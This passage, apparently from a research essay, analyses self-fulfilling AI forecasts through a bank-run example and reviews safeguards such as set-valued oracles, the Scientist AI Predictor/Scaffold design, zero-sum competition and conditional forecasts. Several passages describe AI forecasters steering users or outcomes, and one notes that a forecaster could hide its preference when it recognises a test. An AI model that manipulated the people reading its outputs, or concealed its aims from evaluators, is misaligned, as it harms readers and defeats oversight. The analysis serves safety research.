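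Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This could improve the models' predictions of that behaviour but also changed it, so a trained model's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests language models as advisers whose interests differ from those of the person they advise. The test involves a preference about outcomes, but the adviser reports a fact that is already settled, so its report can't make itself true. The game has several equilibria, including one in which the advice carries no information. The researchers choose the equilibrium, because the benchmark uses the most informative one as its standard.

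### Selection without preferences

A forecaster can come to always forecast 90% without any preference for runs. Retraining from 70% also ends at 90%, and chance events early in training can have a similar selecting effect.

This is a good reply to anyone who infers a hidden goal from a pattern of forecasts. But a forecaster that prefers runs can differ from a learner when conditions change. At the next bank, it will again look for the forecast that produces the most runs, whatever that bank's fixed points are, whereas a learner might settle on a low forecast.

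### Why a good record can't tell them apart

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for its other forecasts. Any forecaster that prints only self-consistent forecasts is calibrated in the long run, whatever its reason for choosing them. If a newspaper prints 90% for ten separate banks, the chance that exactly nine suffer runs is 38.7% whether the newspaper wants runs, likes predictable worlds or started at 70%, so the outcomes are no evidence of why it chose 90%.

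Suppose a newspaper's owner also owns 50 of the 100 banks it covers, and all 100 have the same f. The newspaper prints 10% for the owner's banks and 90% for the others. About five of the owner's banks suffer runs, and about 45 of the others do. The newspaper appears very good at telling weak banks from strong ones, although the banks did not differ until it published. A suspicious reader might notice who owns which banks, but the newspaper could answer that the competitors' banks were weaker, and its record would support this claim.

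A record can still identify some forecasters. One that maximises its quadratic score publishes 100% for the original bank, and about one bank in 20 then survives. A learner's early record would also show its forecasts climbing from 70% towards 90%. But once it has settled, its forecasts and their outcomes look the same as those of other forecasters that publish 90%. To find out why it publishes 90%, someone has to change the conditions and see whether the forecast changes.

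### Tests that could separate them

Each entry in this table is the chance of a run that the newspaper ends up printing. Each column after the first two changes one thing about the bank example. The first three forecasters know f and print only self-consistent forecasts, and the one that prefers predictability breaks ties by printing the higher number.

| What selects the forecast | Original bank | Question reworded | Lowest fixed point moved to 5% | 0.1 deducted after a run | Training restarted from 50% |
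|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for runs | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Taste for predictability | 90% | 10% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| Habit of giving the highest number | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Maximising the quadratic score | 100% | 100% | about 0% | 3% | 100% |
| Retraining from a first answer of 70% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

**Rewording.** The newspaper asks its forecaster for the chance that the bank survives the day, then converts the answer to the chance of a run before printing it. The self-consistent answers are now 10%, 40% and 90%. A forecaster that wants runs changes its answer from 90% to 10%, so the printed forecast stays the same. A forecaster that prefers predictable outcomes still chooses between 10% and 90%, because renaming the outcomes makes neither easier to predict. If this forecaster or the one with the number habit answers 90% again, the printed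 chance of a run falls to 10%. Retraining from an answer of 70% also ends at 90%, because 70% now means a 30% chance of a run.

Rewording can't reliably distinguish a preference for runs from a preference for predictability, because the latter might break ties in a way that doesn't depend on the wording. Telling them apart requires two outer forecasts that differ in how predictable they make the event. If the lowest fixed point is 5% instead of 10%, its quadratic honest score is 0.905, against 0.82 at 90%. A forecaster that prefers predictability then switches from 90% to 5%, while one that prefers runs stays at 90%. However, this test requires a second bank with a different reaction function, and a preference might apply to only one of the banks.

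Changing the scoring rule to deduct 0.1 after every run moves the score-maximiser from a forecast of 100% to about 3%. With the deduction, its expected score is 0.836 at 3% and 0.797 at 100%. Any deduction above about 0.056 makes it switch.

The newspaper could also measure the strength of a preference by raising the deduction gradually until the forecaster switches. Suppose a score-maximiser also values a run at 0.1 points of score. It behaves as if it received a bonus of 0.1 after every run, so the deduction has to exceed about 0.156 before it switches. This works only if the forecaster would give up some score to satisfy its preference. The one in the top row of the table uses its preference only to choose among honest forecasts, so no deduction will make it switch. The forecaster must also know about the new rule and respond to it. A network that learned to favour extreme forecasts under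 the old rule might continue to do so under the new one.

Changing the starting forecast can change where retraining ends, but a forecaster that solves for the fixed points and applies a preference gives the same answer from any start. A forecast that changes with the start is therefore good evidence of learning. It doesn't establish that the learning was ordinary retraining, because a forecaster trained in small steps to raise its score, including through its influence on readers, also depends on where it starts. The dividing line between starts that lead to low and high forecasts is about 52% for that forecaster and 60% for ordinary retraining. Starting at 55% distinguishes the two, because ordinary retraining then falls to 10% and the score-trained forecaster rises to 100%.

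Only someone who can repeat the training can run this test. With a large model, it would also be unclear what to change, because the model has no single starting forecast. Its earlier training may also have given it a tendency that every restart shares.

All the tests require knowing which forecasts are self-consistent. To discover that 10% is self-consistent for a real bank, someone has to publish a forecast of roughly 10% for that bank or for others like it. An experimenter could avoid this by simulating the depositors and choosing their reaction function. But a forecaster that cares about real runs has no reason to care about simulated ones, so it might show no preference in the simulation. And if it recognised a test on a real bank, it could hide its preference by publishing a different self-consistent forecast, without losing accuracy.

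## Can the choice be taken away from the forecaster?

If tests can't reliably reveal a forecaster's preferences, a designer can try to keep those preferences from affecting the forecast. Some proposals allow the forecaster only one answer. Others allow several but remove any reward for preferring one of them. This second kind protects the depositors less, because they may still get the 90% forecast.

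### Announcing a set of probabilities

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, Jobst Heitzig proposes that the forecaster announce a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Requiring that the true probability after the announcement should lie in the set still leaves the forecaster a choice, because the set containing only 10% and the set containing only 90% both meet this requirement. The full range from 0 to 100% also meets it but gives readers no information.

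Heitzig's stronger requirement takes account of what readers may do with the set. Someone who reads "10% or 30%" may settle on 10% and act on that. The set should therefore contain the result of every such narrowing, and nothing else. If C is the announced set and f(C) is the true probability once readers act on C, the requirement is

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C},

where C′ stands for each subset of C in turn. One of these subsets is the empty set, which Heitzig interprets as a refusal to answer. So f(∅) is the baseline, and every permitted set has to contain it.

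Suppose the bank's baseline is 30%, and readers who see several numbers act on the highest. The set must contain 30%, because that is the chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. If readers act on 30%, the chance is 24.6%, so the set must also contain 24.6%. Acting on 24.6% leads to 19.5%, which leads to 15.5%, then 12.7%, and so on towards 10%. Heitzig also requires the set to include any limit that its members approach, so it must contain 10%.

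A smallest set of this kind always exists, by the *Knaster–Tarski theorem*. The theorem applies to rules that turn sets into sets and never give a smaller result for a larger set. Each such rule has a smallest set that it leaves unchanged. For forecasts, a set is safe if no reading of it leads to a probability outside it. The full range from 0 to 100% is safe. The values common to all safe sets also form a safe set, because any reading of them is a reading of every safe set, so its result lies in all of them. This is the smallest safe set. Every value in it is produced by some reading, because removing a value that no reading produces would leave a smaller safe set.

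The common part can't be empty, because every safe set contains the baseline. This is also why the set containing only 10% no longer qualifies when the baseline is 30%.

### The interval version

Heitzig also considers announcing an interval, because a list of isolated numbers is awkward to publish. The smallest permitted interval runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction from the baseline would reach. This result assumes that f is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that the reaction to an interval always lies within the range of reactions to its individual values.

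The bank's f meets the first assumption on the intervals below, because its slight dip near zero lies outside them. The second is an extra assumption, because the bank's f describes only reactions to single numbers.

| Baseline | Smallest interval | True chance if readers act on any part of it | Smallest interval with every self-consistent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% to 30% | 10% to 24.6% | 10% to 90% |
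| 70% | 70% to 90% | 71.8% to 90% | 10% to 90% |

The last column shows Heitzig's "even-handed" variant, whose range must contain the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. The range is the same for both baselines, so it doesn't favour either end, but a depositor learns very little from "between 10% and 90%". Heitzig leaves open which of the two versions is better.

Both versions remove the forecaster's choice, but only if someone else has fixed the version, the baseline and the reactions. The smallest interval is essentially the earlier rule of iterating from the baseline, except that it leaves the starting point visible. Like that rule, it is sensitive to small errors when the baseline is near 60%.

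Outcomes wouldn't reveal a mistake about the baseline. Suppose the true baseline is 61%, but the newspaper believes it is 59% and announces "10% to 59%" instead of "61% to 90%". Any reader who acts on part of that range helps to produce a probability within it, so the announcement comes true. If the newspaper relies on its forecaster for the baseline, a forecaster that wants runs could get the lower range announced by lowering its estimate two points.

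Reporting the whole set also passes the choice to readers, who must decide how to act on it. If cautious depositors act on the worst case, "10% to 90%" leads to a 90% chance of a run. If they act on the midpoint, it leads to a 47.6% chance. A newspaper that knows how its readers respond to a range therefore knows how likely a run will be if it publishes that range.

The second assumption is doubtful for a bank, because a vague forecast can itself alarm depositors. Suppose depositors act on the top of the range, and every 10 points of width adds another 5 points to the chance of a run, up to a maximum of 100%. From a baseline of 30%, the smallest permitted interval then expands to between 10% and 100%. The newspaper would need to know about this reaction in advance, but Heitzig lists estimating reactions to sets that nobody has announced as an open problem.

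### Handing the choice to a written rule

Heitzig presents the proposal as a complement to the Scientist AI, a design from LawZero. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes the design as an attempt to build a highly intelligent system while limiting its goal-directedness and what it can do in the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, gives the technical version, which separates the Predictor from the Scaffold. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data, and training must not reward or select it for what happens after people read its forecasts. Its only task is to compute f(p), which has one value for each p, so it never chooses between 10%, 60% and 90%.

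The Scaffold has to choose among self-consistent forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues require it to follow explicit criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. If no forecast is self-consistent, it can print one that is close to self-consistent.

Their design also includes a guardrail, which compares the probability of harm if a forecast is printed with a baseline, the probability if the newspaper prints nothing. It withholds the forecast if printing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above the baseline's. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the harm is a run, the baseline is 30% and the largest permitted rise is 1. The log-odds are −0.85 at 30%, 0.41 at 60% and 2.20 at 90%, so the guardrail blocks the 60% and 90% forecasts and leaves only 10%. With a baseline of 70%, it blocks only 90%, and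 the preference for less harm then selects 10% over 60%.

This design still allows multiple self-consistent forecasts, but it chooses among them using a written rule with an explicit definition of harm. Heitzig offers the smallest set as a criterion that needs no view about harm. But as Heitzig acknowledges, the Scaffold publishes a single output, which the set-valued proposal doesn't supply.

The rule is only as good as the Predictor's estimates. The bank's curve lies at most 5.4 points below the diagonal between 10% and 60%. If the Predictor overestimated the chance of a run by 5.5 points after every forecast up to 60%, with the error fading to zero by 90%, 90% would appear to be the only self-consistent forecast. The Scaffold prefers less harm but would have no other forecast to select, and the newspaper's record would still be perfectly calibrated.

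Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors, and training does not favour such a pattern. This seems plausible for elaborate patterns of error. But a mild, consistent pessimism about low forecasts is much simpler, and may not be rare among trained Predictors.

They also give an example in which many forecasts are self-consistent. A point moves along a line, and its chance of stepping right equals the forecast as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A forecaster could therefore steer the point. But a Predictor that fully met their symmetry condition would have to treat left and right alike, so any pull to the right at position 3 would come with an equal pull to the left at position −3. It couldn't steer the point towards position 5 from both 3 and −3, although it could still steer it towards zero. The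 bank's f has no such mirror symmetry, so the example is less reassuring in the bank's case.

### Forecasting a world where nobody reads the answer

The method of hiding a random share of forecasts and training only on those goes back to Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). A forecaster trained this way is supposed to answer as if nobody will read its answer. If nobody reads it, the chance of a run stays at the baseline whatever the forecaster writes, so only one forecast is correct.

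Heitzig objects that such a forecast describes a world in which nobody reads it, when in fact whoever asked the question will. If the baseline chance of a run is 30%, the newspaper prints 30%, and the chance becomes 24.6% once people read the forecast.

How serious this objection is depends on how readers react to the forecast. For this bank, the error never exceeds 5.4 points for any baseline between 10% and 90%, and some depositors might accept that to get a forecaster who has no choice to abuse. The objection is decisive for the bank whose regulator steps in when the forecast reaches 50%. If the baseline is 80%, the newspaper prints 80%, the regulator rescues the bank and the chance of a run falls to 20%.

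Hiding the answers is also difficult. Rubi and Johannes point out that people who want an answer will rephrase the question until they see one. A forecast that people did read then influences the hidden forecast's outcome, so training on that outcome favours fixed points again.

Having several forecasters can bring the fixed points back even if the training works, as with the two companies that predict semiconductor prices. Rubi and Johannes also consider a stronger version of the design, in which each forecaster predicts what would happen if it didn't exist. With n such forecasters, each predicts the effect of the other n − 1, so the reasoning goes n steps deep.

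Suppose the baseline is 30% and the bank's readers react to several identical forecasts as they would to one. A lone newspaper then prints 30%, two newspapers each print 24.6%, three each print 19.5% and ten each print 10.0%. With a baseline of 70%, ten newspapers each print 87%. There is still only one possible forecast for a given baseline and number of newspapers, but adding newspapers moves it towards the fixed points that the design was meant to avoid.

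Even a single forecaster may run into this. If it imagines a world without itself, it may predict that people would build a replacement and ask that instead. It could imagine a world where nobody can build forecasting systems, but Rubi and Johannes say nobody knows how to train it to do that. Such a world might also be too different from ours for the forecast to be useful.

### Making forecasters compete

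Hudson lets forecasts influence the world but removes the reward for exploiting that influence. Each forecaster's reward is its accuracy score minus the average accuracy score of its competitors, so the rewards always add to zero. A forecaster that makes the world easier to predict helps its competitors as much as itself.

Hudson's method is for a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each of several actions and then takes one. In the earlier example, two options had true chances of success of 50% and 25%, and a lone forecaster gained by claiming that the better one had only a 20% chance. Suppose two forecasters both make this claim. The decision-maker takes the worse option, and each forecaster scores zero. In one version of the method, the decision-maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each action, so if either forecaster switched to the honest 50%, the decision-maker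 would take the better option. The honest forecaster's expected squared error would then be 0.25 and the other's 0.34, so the honest forecaster would gain 0.09 by switching.

Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters who know the true probabilities, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium, and every forecaster is honest about that action. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this type can achieve this. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce the right incentives by accident.

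In the experiments with small networks and a simulated user, ordinary training had taught the networks to steer the user. Hudson compared it with two zero-sum versions. In one, the network competed against an exact copy of its predictions. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed.

Under both zero-sum versions, accuracy rose across all the actions, and the simulated user's results kept improving past the point where they levelled off under ordinary training. In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to steer the user. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced the steering faster and further than removing the incentive for it, and the difference was statistically significant. Competition against an exact copy did about as well as removing the incentive. The results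 are encouraging, but they come from a toy environment, and the theorem assumes that all the forecasters have the same information.

In the bank case, no decision-maker chooses between actions, so Hudson's theorem doesn't determine what two competing newspapers would print. Suppose readers act on the average of the two forecasts and scoring is zero-sum, with each newspaper's score equal to its rival's squared error minus its own. If both print 90%, they tie. If one switches to 10%, readers act on 50% and the chance of a run is 47.6%. The switcher's squared error is then 0.141 and its rival's is 0.180, so the switcher scores higher than it would have by staying at 90%.

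When both newspapers print 10%, neither can gain by changing its number. Printing a higher number would help a newspaper only if it raised the average above 60%, and even printing 100% would raise it to just 55%. Both printing 10% is the only equilibrium.

If readers instead believe whichever newspaper is more alarming, no pair of forecasts is stable unless the newspapers randomise. When both print 90%, one can print 91%, which raises the true chance to 90.6% and leaves that newspaper closer to the truth than its rival. So competition removes the reward for making runs predictable, but which forecast it selects, if any, depends on how readers combine the two newspapers' forecasts.

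### Conditional forecasts

A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an event for each value of some other variable. Boeken and colleagues show that forecasting this way leaves a single self-consistent forecast if the forecast affects the event only through that variable.

In one example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing prevents the outbreak. No single probability is a correct forecast, because one above 50% prevents the outbreak and any other allows it. But the conditional forecast "an outbreak without distancing, none with it" is correct whatever the policymakers decide, and it is the only forecast correct in both cases.

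They also prove a converse. Suppose you know only which variables can affect which. If the forecast could influence the event by a route that the conditioning variable doesn't cover, then at least one possible world consistent with what you know has no correct conditional forecast.

Conditional forecasts don't remove the incentive to lie, as the example with the 50% and 25% options shows. In another example, from Hudson, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the care and a 20% chance with it. A forecaster that gives one number for these patients scores best by saying 70%, so they don't get the care. A forecaster that gives a number for each option scores best by saying 90% without the care and something higher with it. The hospital again withholds the care, and the forecast for the option it chose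 is accurate.

Zero-sum scoring can take the choice away from the forecaster. So can grading by accuracy loss, if the hospital also tries each option often enough to expose false forecasts. Boeken and colleagues describe another method, which pays the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a small bonus for accuracy. The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster can't gain by causing a worse decision. To set it, the designer needs to know what the decision-maker values and the smallest gap in expected value between any two options.

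For the bank, the natural variable to condition on is the share of depositors who withdraw. The newspaper could print the chance that the bank fails if 5%, 20% or 50% of depositors withdraw. Only one set of these numbers is correct, as long as the forecast affects the bank only through withdrawals and not, say, through lenders who read the newspaper.

But a run consists of withdrawals, so forecasting a run if half the depositors withdraw doesn't help a depositor who wants to know whether half will. The conditional forecast removes the newspaper's choice by leaving the original question unanswered, and the depositors still have to guess what the others will do.

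### Choosing by welfare

The remaining option is to publish the self-consistent forecast that would be best for people. For the bank, this is presumably 10%. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) shows what can happen when nobody considers which forecast would be best for people.

In a *collective-risk game*, each player starts with an endowment and can pay part of it to cooperate. If the number of cooperators in a group falls below a threshold, everyone in the group risks losing their endowment. Paying is worthwhile for a player only when the group would otherwise be one cooperator short. Here, a forecaster also predicts what each player will do. In the simplest version, the players believe the forecast completely and respond in their own interest.

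Take a single group of ten players with endowments of 1, where cooperation costs 0.2, five cooperators are enough, and failure brings a 40% risk of losing everything. Two kinds of forecast come true:

| Forecast | Expected payoff of each cooperator | Expected payoff of each non-cooperator | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cooperates | – | 0.6 | 6 |
| Exactly five named players cooperate | 0.8 | 1 | 9 |

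Suppose the forecaster uses repeated retraining, so it predicts that everyone will do what they did last time. If it first predicts seven cooperators, each player concludes that the group will reach the threshold without them, and nobody cooperates. The forecaster then predicts that nobody will cooperate, and this forecast comes true. If it first predicts two cooperators, each player concludes that the group will fail anyway, with the same result.

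If the first forecast is four cooperators, the six predicted non-cooperators each see that one more contribution is needed, so all six cooperate, while the four predicted cooperators each see only three others and stop. The next forecast is therefore six cooperators, which again leads to none. Cooperation lasts only if the first forecast is exactly five. If every number from zero to ten is equally likely at the start, retraining ends with nobody cooperating with probability 10/11. With 100 players and a threshold of 50, the probability is 100/101.

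Góis and colleagues prove the general result for one fully connected group with a threshold above one player. Retraining settles within two steps, and the probability that it ends with no cooperation is at least 1 minus a term proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of players. So retraining finds a stable, accurate forecast, but with high probability it leaves the players in the worse of two outcomes that the forecaster could have predicted accurately.

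They also simulated networks of 20 players, with an average of about two neighbours each, who trusted the forecaster more or less depending on its past accuracy. A neural network trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was as low as 20% or 30%. One trained for welfare achieved more cooperation but was less accurate.

That loss of accuracy matters because choosing the best honest forecast is different from telling people whatever has the best effects. Góis and colleagues give an example where the two conflict. Three players stand in a row. Each forms a group with their neighbours, and a group succeeds only if two thirds of its members cooperate. The only forecast that comes true is that nobody cooperates. All three groups can succeed only if the forecaster misleads the middle player, who would otherwise leave the cooperating to the other two. Góis and colleagues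 say that deliberately publishing a wrong forecast is unethical, but that several forecasts may be equally correct. A welfare rule restricted to self-consistent forecasts excludes deliberately wrong ones, though it can't help these three players.

Welfare doesn't always single out one forecast either. In the group of ten, 252 different forecasts name five cooperators. Each comes true and gives the same total of 9, but they differ in who bears the burden of cooperating. A rule based only on the total can't separate them, so somebody has to decide what is fair or draw lots.

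To apply a welfare rule to the bank, the forecaster must decide whose losses count. Depositors prefer a 10% chance of a run, but a competing bank might gain from 90%, and taxpayers may care mainly about what a rescue would cost. The difficulty is clearer in an election, where forecasts of 20% and 80% for the same candidate could both be self-consistent if voters tend to join the likely winner. A pollster who chose between them by welfare would be helping to choose the government, and most people would not want the pollster to have that power. But a pollster who retrains from an arbitrary starting point also influences who wins, without having to give a reason.

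Once the newspaper knows that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if printed, choosing one means choosing how likely a run will be. That is a practical decision, like setting an interest rate, and the people affected can reasonably ask who made it, by what rule, and whether the rule was public before anyone knew which forecast it would select.
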